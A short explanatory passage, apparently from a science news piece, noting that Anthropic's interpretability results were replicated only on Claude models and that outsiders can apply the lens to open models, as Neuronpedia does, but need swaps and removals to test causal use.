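The Anthropic researchers repeated their main results on three models, but all three are versions of Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't run the swaps on it. They can apply the lens to open models, and the website Neuronpedia already shows such readings. Those readings can show whether similar words appear in other models, but researchers would need the swaps and removals to find out whether those models use the words in the same way.
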